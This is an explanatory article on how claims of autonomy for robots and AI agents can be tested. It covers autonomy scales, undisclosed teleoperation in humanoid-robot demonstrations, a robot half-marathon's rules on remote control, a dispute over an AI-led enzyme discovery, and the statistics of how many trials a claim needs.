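# How claims of autonomy for AI agents and robots are tested in the real world

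## What does it mean to say that a machine acts autonomously?

An autonomy claim is a statement that a system does a given task, under given conditions, without a person controlling or correcting it. Companies and researchers make such claims about robots that handle objects, vehicles on public roads, and software agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal on a computer. These claims matter to buyers, passengers and regulators because a machine that needs a person in the background costs more to run and fails in different ways from one that does not. They are hard to compare because the people who build and study these machines use "autonomous" to describe several different properties.

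In robotics, "autonomy" usually means operating for a long period without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies that idea to software, defining an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the word "agent" has no agreed meaning either. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", a definition based on the user's absence. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own steps and tool use, and a program could arguably meet it while a person approved everything it did.

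### Autonomy, capability, automation and reliability

Feng and colleagues distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its autonomy. In their examples, an agent with excellent test results has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, but one whose only tool is a calculator can have a great deal if it works through sums in the background all day unsupervised.

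Automation is a looser word. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, applies it to everything that machines do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people would do it directly. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which automation means a machine carrying out a fixed routine. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of a factory arm that repeats one sequence of motions without sensing anything, and continues even when a part is missing. The arm would score highly on a test of independence alone, because nobody helps it. Mirsky rates it at zero because it makes no decisions.

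The boundary between following a routine and making a decision is not sharp. In the late 1970s, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a routine for a remote manipulator to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, made half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the cycle. The routine was fixed, but it included a sensor reading and a choice. It is probably more productive to ask how much variation a machine can cope with than to look for the point where routine becomes decision. The operating conditions describe that variation by listing the places, times, objects and circumstances for which the maker says the system works. The factory arm's operating conditions include a part in exactly the right spot. Once someone writes that down, the claim that the arm works alone is true, but limited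 to those conditions.

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, not how often it succeeds on average. Suppose two robots each fold eight garments in ten. One fails on every garment with sleeves and no others, so its owner can plan around it. The other fails at random. The average success rate doesn't show this difference, or whether a person was helping.

### What the main scales grade

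The oldest scale still in wide use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which describes ten levels at which people and computers might share control of remote arms and sensors. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

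This scale grades authority over a decision. It does not cover where the machine works, for how long, or who deals with a breakdown. A single number also cannot show that a system gathers information without help but leaves the choice of action to a person. For this reason, Sheridan and two colleagues later split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting.

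Driving has its own scale, the standard J3016, which the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2014. It classifies driving systems by who performs the driving task and who must act when something goes wrong. The September 2026 edition introduced plain descriptors, which call Levels 1 and 2 driver support. Level 1 supports steering or speed, Level 2 supports both, and the driver supervises continually at either level. At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, and a human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 it drives under defined conditions and needs no human to mitigate risk. Level 5 covers all conditions in which humans can drive.

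The two most important ideas are operating conditions and fallback. For vehicles, the operating conditions are called the operational design domain, and they can be very narrow. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Fallback is the duty to respond when the system can no longer drive normally. If a radar sensor fails at Level 3, the car alerts its user and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, while the user takes over. At Level 4, the system has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lamps. A Level 4 shuttle limited to one campus can therefore drive in fewer places than a Level 3 car on a national motorway network, yet rely less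 on the people inside it.

Feng and colleagues grade the autonomy of software agents on five levels, according to the role left to the user. In their running example, a user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request are the same at every level, and only the division of work between the user and the agent changes.

| User's role | How the work goes | Control the user keeps |
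|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | The whole workflow; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user may keep the data analysis | Can edit or take over the agent's work at any point |
| Consultant | The agent plans and researches, and asks which literature to pursue | Can comment, pause and request changes, with no direct takeover |
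| Approver | The agent picks sources and format, and stops for logins and sign-off | Can approve, reject or remove an obstacle |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

### Where the scales disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over how autonomy relates to capability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from what the agent can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, agrees that the two differ, but it has an assessor grade what the system can do and uses that grade as the upper limit on autonomy. The organisation then lowers the level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. Reversibility matters a lot in this procedure. A coding agent's changes to a stored program are easy to undo, whereas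 an agent's commands to a chemical plant may not be.

Zheng and colleagues also object that scales modelled on the driving levels combine capability and permission in a single progression. SAE International would dispute this, since its levels describe roles and imply no ranking by merit or sophistication. The objection still has some force, because a feature belongs at Level 4 only if it can reach a safe stop whenever necessary, which is a capability even though the standard presents it as a role.

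There is also disagreement about whether a level can be measured. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify one. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the feature to do, so a Level 4 feature on a test car remains Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. This seriously limits the label's use in checking an autonomy claim, because a record of the manufacturer's intention is not evidence that the manufacturer has achieved it.

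Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation. The evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, then answers its questions in the round after that, and so on until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level. The test is attractive because it bases the level on a measured result, but it fits poorly with the view that autonomy is independent of capability. An agent given a stronger model will probably need less help, so its level will rise even if its interface stays the same. The procedure measures how much help a system needs for a given task, which is arguably more useful for testing a claim.

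In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) collect criticisms of the levels of driving automation, including that readers assume a higher level is better and that the scheme barely accounts for control shared between people and machines, or for roads, infrastructure and context of use. They cite a survey from before any Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. They also concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to produce. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and obey their users, and so do not govern themselves. Some American states, however, use the word in law for roughly Level 3 and above.

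### The forms of human involvement

An intervention is any human act during a run that corrects or resets the system, approves its actions, or takes over from it. People can also contribute before a run, between runs, or by being present. Demonstration videos seldom show any of this.

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. The person supplies the skill, so a teleoperated run is no evidence of autonomy. For vehicles, SAE International uses the term "remote driving" because authors define teleoperation inconsistently, and it states that remote driving "is not driving automation".

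Remote assistance is advice or a decision that a person elsewhere sends to a system that still controls its own movements. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around roadworks. SAE's standard permits remote assistance at Level 4, but a feature that sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback belongs at Level 3. So a vehicle can be at Level 4 and still depend on staff to finish some of its trips, and any count of interventions has to include remote assistance.

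Software agents usually need a user to approve their steps. A single click can determine whether an agent succeeds or fails. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money unaided with one that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval, and judge the risks of the two to be similar. Approval may also be a very weak check, since users who lose interest tend to approve steps without examining them. Users do not always understand their role, either. Lassiter and Bent report a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

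In robotics laboratories, people commonly reset the robot and its surroundings between trials. A trial is one attempt at a task from a set starting state, scored by a stated rule. To restore that state, somebody might put a shirt back on the table, free the gripper or restart the program. This is a sound way to measure a skill, but it shows little about recovery, which means noticing that something has gone wrong and returning to a state from which the task can be finished. In a home or a warehouse, a dropped object stays on the floor until the robot or a person picks it up.

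Standby monitoring means that a person watches the machine and acts only if needed, so a log may show no interventions for a whole day even though someone was supervising. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a difficulty with this arrangement. Designers automate the normal work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which can expand the problems with the human operator that they had hoped to remove.

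Before a run begins, staff prepare the site by mapping the building, fixing the lighting, clearing the floor or putting up a fence. This work does not count as intervention, so it belongs in the operating conditions. Mirsky's example of full autonomy under constraints is a warehouse robot inside a fenced facility, where the claim is true partly because of the fence. People who steer robots by hand to record training examples also finish their work before the trial starts, but that work determines which objects and rooms count as new.

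### The six parts of a testable claim

No test could refute the claim "our robot folds laundry autonomously" as it stands. If the robot crumples a shirt, its maker can answer that the shirt was inside out, that the table was too small, or that the claim didn't cover shirts. If a technician steps in, the maker can call that maintenance. To rule out such excuses, a claim has to specify the system, the task, the operating conditions, the permitted human involvement, the duration and the standard of success. The version below does so with invented numbers.

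| Part | The laundry claim, made testable |
|---|---|
| System | One named robot model, with its hardware and software frozen before the test |
| Task | Take clean, dry garments one at a time from a basket, fold them and stack them |
| Operating conditions | T-shirts, trousers and towels, in homes and of makes absent from training; ordinary room light; a clear table one metre wide |
| Permitted human involvement | A resident fills the basket and removes the stack; nobody else controls, advises, resets or touches the robot, on site or remotely |
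| Duration | Eight hours without a break |
| Standard of success | At least 90 percent of garments folded within three minutes each, flat and inside a marked rectangle; a dropped garment counts as a failure |

The system entry has to cover the software because many current robots move according to a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings into movements. The policy is often a vision-language-action model, which is built on a model pretrained on images and text and turns camera views and a written instruction into movements. If the maker retrains the policy halfway through the test, the rest of the test measures a different system. The operating conditions make this a claim about transfer, which is performance on objects, places or tasks that were absent from training. Without the words "absent from training", a robot could pass after practising for a month on the same five shirts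 used in the test.

The standard of success is a success rate, the share of trials in which the machine completes the whole task. Developers often also report a progress score, the average share of the task's steps or criteria that the machine meets across all trials, including failed ones. The two can differ widely. If folding a garment takes five steps and a robot completes four of them on every garment before dropping it, its progress score is 80 percent and its success rate is zero.

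The parts of the claim also affect one another. At three minutes a garment, the robot handles 160 garments in eight hours, and a 90 percent success rate allows 16 failures. Because nobody may reset the robot, it must recover from each failure and go on to the next garment, so a sleeve caught in the gripper in the second hour could end the run. A robot with the same success rate in separate trials, with a technician resetting it after each one, might never complete the eight hours. A single remote correction would also refute the claim, however well the robot folded.

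A commercial laundry might prefer a much narrower claim: the machine handles identical towels at a table bolted to the floor, and a worker clears at most two jams in a shift. This claim is for less autonomy and explicitly allows two jams, but it is just as easy to refute, because a third jam in the same shift would disprove it.

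## How can an outsider tell whether a person was helping?

The permitted human involvement is the hardest of the six parts of a testable claim for an outsider to check. Anyone can count the shirts a robot arm folds in a video, but the video rarely shows whether the arm's commands came from a person or from software. A viewer who knows how companies put demonstrations together can rule out some possibilities, and a visitor who can touch the machine and read its records can rule out many more.

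### How a demonstration misleads without a false statement

The simplest way to mislead an audience is to keep the operator out of its sight. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, describes a case at a technology conference. A speaker asked his humanoid robot for a hug and the robot embraced him, while someone just out of the audience's view controlled its every movement with a headset and a remote. The speaker did not have to claim anything, because people who see a robot respond to a spoken request tend to assume that it understood it.

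A record of the robot's network traffic might expose a remote operator, but cameras pointed at the stage will not. Teleoperation needs a link that carries the robot's camera pictures to the operator and the operator's commands back, and a visitor can ask the maker to cut that link while the robot is working. If the robot carries on with a task that needs new decisions, nobody was steering it. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because some robots run their policy on a computer elsewhere and need the link for that. A control log can resolve this if it records whether each command came from the policy or from an operator's device. The maker keeps the log and could edit it, so a copy the visitor takes on the spot is much stronger evidence than one that arrives a week later.

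A maker can hide more in a video. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, the robotics researcher Dipam Patel of Purdue University advises viewers to check the playback speed. Robots usually move very slowly, and some companies disclose that their videos play at two or four times normal speed. If a robot seems to keep pace with a person in a video played at four times normal speed, it takes four times as long as the person. Even without a disclosure, viewers can tell that a video is sped up from a wall clock in the frame or a passer-by who walks oddly fast.

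Cuts in a video can remove a failed grasp, or the technician who freed the gripper. Just Tech describes a laboratory where a humanoid robot failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. When it succeeded, in a jittery and hesitant motion, the team used the moment as one second of its demonstration video. The footage was real, but it left out the failures and the engineers who had guided movements by hand and arranged the space to suit the robot.

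Uncut footage with a clock in view rules out speeding up and cutting. But it doesn't show how many other takes the maker discarded, and a robot that usually fails will still produce a flawless take if the crew films for long enough. An outsider therefore needs to know the number of attempts, and the maker has to commit to that number before filming begins. Complete logs also help, because a gap in the run numbers points to a missing attempt.

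Rehearsal is harder to detect, because an uncut video of a rehearsed route looks the same as one of a robot finding its way. The maker can map a corridor, practise the same path for weeks and set every object on a mark. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley who cofounded the company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any setting is much harder than one backflip on a stage. An outsider can test for rehearsal by changing something without warning. If a visitor moves the bottle a hand's width to the left, a robot replaying a fixed sequence will reach for where the bottle was.

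A hidden operator can cope with surprises easily, often better than a policy would. A robot's success with everything a visitor thinks of is therefore no evidence against teleoperation, and a very graceful response to something bizarre should, if anything, raise suspicion. Supporting a claim of autonomy requires both a surprise and a record of the commands.

Camera framing can also hide human help. At a robot racing competition, the researcher in Just Tech watched a humanoid get through an obstacle course with four engineers around it. Two held a frame to catch the robot if it fell, and the other two steered it by keyboard and remote. The camera showed only the robot, and a wider shot would have changed what viewers made of it. Jonathan Hurst, who cofounded the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people who see a human-shaped robot dance assume it can do whatever a person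 who dances can do, which is one reason so little deception is needed.

### Tesla's Optimus, in October 2024 and December 2025

The best-known case of undisclosed help is Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024. The company's humanoid Optimus robots walked among the guests, served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Optimus "will basically do anything you want". *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which the company did not advertise. A voice from at least one robot did say, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous."

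The following week a Tesla engineer, Milan Kovac, publicly confirmed the help, writing that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event*. His wording leaves the amount of help unclear, since "to some extent" could refer to the talking, the hands, the walking or all of them. Adam Jonas, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, concluded that the event was "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility". This seems right, because a teleoperated demonstration can show that a robot's hands, motors and balance are good enough for a task, but not whether any policy could use them as well as the operator did.

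Tesla replied with a video of Optimus walking around one of its facilities. In on-screen text, Tesla said the robot could explore unseen spaces autonomously, using neural networks that ran on its onboard computer. That last detail is useful because a robot that runs its policy on board should keep working when its communication link is cut. However, Tesla chose the building and made the video.

The evidence about the fall in Miami is much weaker. In December 2025, at a Tesla event called "Autonomy Visualized", an Optimus robot handing out water bottles knocked some off a desk. It then raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. A visitor's video appeared on Reddit, where some viewers guessed that the robot had copied a remote operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. Tesla did not immediately respond to questions from *Fortune*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the cause as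 unknown.

The guess fits the gesture and what Tesla had done the year before. But Tesla has also trained its robots with workers who wore motion-capture suits and headsets, so a policy could in principle have learned the movement from those recordings. Studying the video won't show which explanation is right, but the control log for those few seconds would.

Musk has also made some claims that are specific enough to be either true or false. In October 2025 he described the movements in a martial-arts video of Optimus as "AI, not tele-operated", and he said that nobody was controlling the robot when it sparred with an actor at a film premiere. If true, these statements rule out live control, but the robot could still have been repeating a rehearsed routine, as a factory arm does. They therefore give little idea of how much variation the robot can handle.

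### Neo, and the case for teleoperation

1X Technologies, which makes a humanoid for housework called Neo, by contrast told customers about its remote operators. It began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern, who warned that buyers would have to accept that a company representative might look through the robot's cameras to get chores done, within limits on when the operator could act and what they could do. When the *Journal* tried out a Neo, a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

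Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) collects 1X's own statements. On its website, 1X describes Neo as working "autonomously by default", and owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it does not know. The video reviewer Marques Brownlee, who had not tested Neo himself, observed that a person had teleoperated everything in the *Journal*'s test. He also credited 1X with labelling two scenes in which the robot acted alone, one at the front door and one with the dishes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that every action the video portrayed as AI was "100% autonomous", and that the company hoped to ship "a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026".

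All of this is public, but parts of it are hard to test. Working autonomously "by default" would also describe a robot that knows two chores and needs an Expert for twenty others. "Mostly fully autonomous" is just as hard to test. A household needs a list of the chores that Neo does alone, with the success rate for each.

Børnich's main defence of the operators is that they produce training data. While an operator does a chore through the robot, a computer records the camera images and the operator's command at each moment. Engineers then train a policy to give similar commands when it gets similar images. People who make this argument see teleoperation as a necessary stage for the product, since nobody has a ready-made dataset of robots doing housework. Token Runner notes a second argument, from the chief executive of Zeroth, another robot company, who told *The Verge* in January 2026 that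 teleoperation in the home would be necessary for safety.

Daring Fireball, a technology blog, bluntly rejects the training-data argument and describes Neo's actions as entirely remote-controlled. That goes further than the evidence, since 1X labelled two scenes as autonomous. If the recordings teach the robot what 1X expects, operators will need to spend less and less time on each chore; otherwise, the customer has in effect hired a domestic worker who operates an expensive robot remotely. 1X could settle this by publishing the share of Neo's working minutes in which an operator was in control, for each chore, every month. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* mentions a later software update that the company says will reduce human involvement. Publishing that share before and after the update would let outsiders check the claim.

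Teleoperation can also be the product itself. Honda showed its Avatar Robot at the Japanese electronics fair CEATEC in October 2026. Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026) presents it as a way for people to do hands-on work from elsewhere. Anyone who reads the name should expect a person to be involved. The trouble at the Tesla event arose because the operators weren't disclosed, and a sign mentioning them beside the drinks table would have prevented most of it.

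The researcher in Just Tech objects more broadly that the autonomy in headlines "is not a real feature" but a performance that depends on hidden workers. This accurately describes the hug and the obstacle course, but it goes too far as a general claim because it groups the engineer who repaired a robot last week with the operator steering it now. Only the operator's work counts against an autonomy claim, and some machines run without an operator. The complaint that the people behind the machines get too little credit is still valid.

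### What makers put on their own videos

Makers could prevent much of this confusion with one line of text saying whether the robot was acting alone, but most do not. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers of humanoid robots for such a statement, either in the video or on the maker's own page. Three videos, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was acting alone. One, from the Chinese company AGIBOT, was partly labelled. Five gave no indication (three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH). Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions to read. No maker marked the moments in these videos when a person was steering.

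Ten videos are a small sample, and all the clear labels came from one company. A missing label is also weak evidence of a hidden operator. Unitree marked a post in September 2026 "Fully Autonomous" but put no such label on the launch film for its H2-X robot the next month, and Token Runner could not confirm whether anyone had teleoperated the robot in that film. Patel advises taking any demonstration with "a very big pinch of salt" unless the company or research paper explicitly calls it completely autonomous. That is a sensible default, partly because makers can face consequences for a false label. American prosecutors have already charged a company founder with fraud for passing off human labour as AI.

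Figure has also tried to answer doubts about short clips by showing its robots for longer. In June 2025 it published an hour of unbroken video in which a humanoid picked up packages and turned them so that a scanner could read the barcodes. The company said the robot took about four seconds per package and turned about 95 percent of the barcodes correctly. At those rates it handles some 900 packages in an hour and gets about 45 of them wrong, so the video is much more informative than a clip of one good grasp. In May 2026 Figure ran a far longer live stream. The month before, AGIBOT had streamed its robots working an eight-hour shift on a tablet assembly line, as Zhou reports in *Letter from China* (2026).

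A genuine live stream cannot be edited, and if the company announces the start time in advance, it cannot pick the best take either. The stream shows whether a robot can keep going, which was the difficult part of the eight-hour laundry claim. It does not show whether a person is sending the commands, because remote operators can work in shifts. Viewers also cannot see who clears a jam off camera, or whether someone removed the awkward packages beforehand. Even a full day of smooth work at one conveyor is no evidence of how the robot would do at another.

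A published rule on interventions would help with these gaps, which more hours of video will not fix. When Figure tested a robot in homes in September 2026, it stopped any trial in which a person had to step in for safety and counted that trial as a failure. A live stream would be much closer to a test if the company showed that rule beside it, with a running count of interventions and a log that outsiders could inspect.

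### A race that penalised remote control

A contest has an advantage over a company's own video because somebody other than the maker writes the rules and watches the run. The organisers of Beijing's half marathon for humanoid robots tightened the rules in its second year. In the first race, in 2025, robots could run autonomously, follow along or take remote commands from engineers, according to the Beijing government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled*. The race on 19 April 2026 had more than 100 teams in two categories, autonomous and remote-controlled, with a single ranking for both. The organisers multiplied each remote-controlled robot's finishing time by 1.2, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). They then added any penalty time, under the formula reported in Sun's *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*.

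Robots from the phone maker Honor took all the leading places. The multiplier decided the result, because the first robot to cross the line was under remote control.

| Honor's leading robots | Control | Time on the course | Time for the ranking, before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | Autonomous | 50 min 26 s | 50 min 26 s |
| Second | Autonomous | about 51 min | about 51 min |
| Third | Autonomous | about 53 min | about 53 min |
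| First across the line | Remote | 48 min 19 s | about 57 min 59 s |

The remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to beat the champion. *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes 20 seconds, so both machines were faster than any person over the distance. The winner of the 2025 race took 2 hours and 40 minutes.

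The figure of 1.2 is an incentive, not a measure of how much human control helps. Honor's remote-controlled robot beat its best autonomous one by just over two minutes, or about 4 percent, far less than the 20 percent the rule added. One pair of robots is too little evidence to set a better figure. Zhou says the rule is meant to push the whole field towards autonomy, and nearly 40 percent of the robots entered the autonomous category. But the ranking combines speed and independence in one number, so a fast enough remote-controlled robot could still have won.

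Robots in the autonomous category could still receive human help. *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* (Li, 2026) reports that the rules allowed people to intervene in four situations. As the Beijing government (2025) had announced, the organisers also offered each team mapping of the course and support with communications. Barriers kept the human runners away from the robots. The race therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that a robot can steer itself, with limited help, around a closed course that its team could map beforehand. The course was still demanding, with slopes of up to 8 percent and 22 turns, some close to a right angle. One robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier.

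The enforcement was stronger than anything a video offers. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded rule violations, battery swaps and penalties, while chips and pressure-sensitive mats recorded the times. The operators of remote-controlled robots had to stay in their vehicles unless they absolutely needed to get out. The judges could see a person touch a robot but not a steering command sent by radio. The Beijing government's description of the checks does not mention monitoring radio links, so separating autonomous robots from remote-controlled ones depended at least partly on trust.

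### The dispute over a "Claude-led" discovery

A person can help a software agent by choosing the question, giving a hint halfway through or picking the one good answer out of hundreds. The finished result will look the same as if no one had helped, and there is no hidden operator to look for. A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such help from outside.

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its AI model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembled CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and biologists have adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work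 that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying; he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. If that is right, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents through Claude's training or Anthropic's biologists. Anthropic's answer does not address Mestre's suggestion about guidance, because staff could have used their own expertise to steer the search without seeing the Danish results.

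Mestre's suggestion is an inference, however. Two groups that search similar databases for similar patterns can make similar findings independently, as happens in science without AI. The resemblance between the findings cannot show how much either group's software did alone. The phrase "Claude-led" is little help, since a project with a leader can still have many other contributors.

The useful evidence would be the record of the 21 hours, including the instructions that Anthropic's staff wrote at the start, any messages they sent while the agents were working, and the number of candidate systems the agents returned. It would also show who decided that this one deserved attention. If the agents returned hundreds of candidates and a biologist recognised the interesting one, the biologist did an important part of the work, just as a film crew does when it selects a robot's best take.

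Such a record should be easier to produce for a software agent than for a robot, because most of the help people give a software agent is text. But Anthropic holds the record, so an outsider would have to trust that it was complete. A rerun by an independent group would be more convincing. The group could give the same model the original instructions and databases, offer no further advice, and see how often the agents found the system again. The agents would have to work without web access, since they could now look up the answer online.

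## How many trials does a claim need?

Suppose an independent group reruns Anthropic's enzyme search three times without human advice, and the agents find the system every time. Their true success rate could still be low, because a method that works only 37 percent of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of three successes in a row. Complete records can establish that nobody helped, but measuring how often a machine succeeds without help takes repeated trials, usually many more than a demonstration includes.

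### What a clean record proves

Let p be a machine's true failure rate, and assume that every trial has the same chance of failing, regardless of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

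| Trials without a failure | Exact 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 percent | 30 percent |
| 20 | 13.9 percent | 15 percent |
| 50 | 5.8 percent | 6 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |

Twenty perfect folds would therefore not be enough to establish that a laundry robot succeeds at least 90 percent of the time, though 29 would. But a test that allows no failures is harsh, because a robot with a true success rate of 95 percent would fold 29 garments without a mistake only 23 percent of the time.

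A longer test can allow some failures. Over the 160 garments of an eight-hour shift, the robot could fail nine times and still show, with 95 percent confidence, that its true success rate is above 90 percent. The laundry claim allowed 16 failures. That standard is adequate for describing one shift, but a robot that failed 16 times might have a true success rate of only about 85 percent, so its owner should not count on 90 percent the next day.

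Testing for much rarer failures takes far more trials. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats each mile of driving as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the 2013 rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

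The 275 million miles is a minimum, and one death along the way would raise it to roughly 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can provide useful evidence about them.

Kalra calculated in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could cover the required 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on the road has already deployed them, and everyone else on the road is taking part in the test.

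Lorenzo Strigini points out, in a message that Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Strictly, the count of miles should restart with each software update. That is probably unnecessary for a small update, but to count its earlier miles, a company needs other evidence that the update didn't make the car less safe.

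### Long tasks and repeated tasks

If a robot gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it will complete a 20-step task 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). To complete the task in 90 percent of its attempts, it would need to get each step right 99.5 percent of the time.

The same multiplication applies to a working day. If each of the 160 garments has a 1 percent chance of causing a jam that the robot cannot clear, only one shift in five will pass without such a jam. Retrying failed steps greatly improves the odds. If the 20-step robot notices every failed step and can try it once more, with the same 95 percent chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole task succeeds 95 percent of the time.

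However, steps are often not independent. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the success rate for the whole task could be anything from zero to 95 percent. It is 95 percent if all the failures fall in the same 5 percent of runs, perhaps those in poor light, and zero if every run contains exactly one failed step. Testers therefore have to measure the whole task, or at least measure each step's success rate only in the runs that reached it.

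*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it. In 23 trials, one policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but it lifted the pancake in only five trials and completed the task in four. If the five milestones (picking up each spatula, flipping, lifting and completing the task) count equally, the policy's progress score is 68 percent and its success rate is 17 percent. Eighteen of the 19 failures happened at the lifting step, so an engineer would do better to work on lifting than on making every step slightly more reliable.

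Failures also cluster by starting position. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five arrangements of the shirt, five times each. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Twenty-five such trials are good evidence about those five arrangements, but much weaker evidence about shirts in general than trials from 25 different arrangements would be. The rule of three overstates what a series of trials without a failure shows if the trials are nearly identical.

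For software agents, testers often use two measures of repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of independent trials, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight trials (pass@8) is 99.999999 percent, and its chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8) is 43 percent. Pass@8 is relevant if something can easily pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs automatic checks on eight versions of a program. A shop whose agent issues refunds needs pass^8, because each customer gets whatever the agent does the first time.

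Both formulas need the success rate on each task, not the average across tasks, because an agent may fail consistently on the same tasks, like the robot that failed only on garments with sleeves. If an agent always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its pass@8 and pass^8, averaged over the tasks, are both 90 percent. Testers can tell this agent from an erratic one only by repeating each task, which is why pass^k is one of the reliability measures for software agents.

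### The best of ten takes

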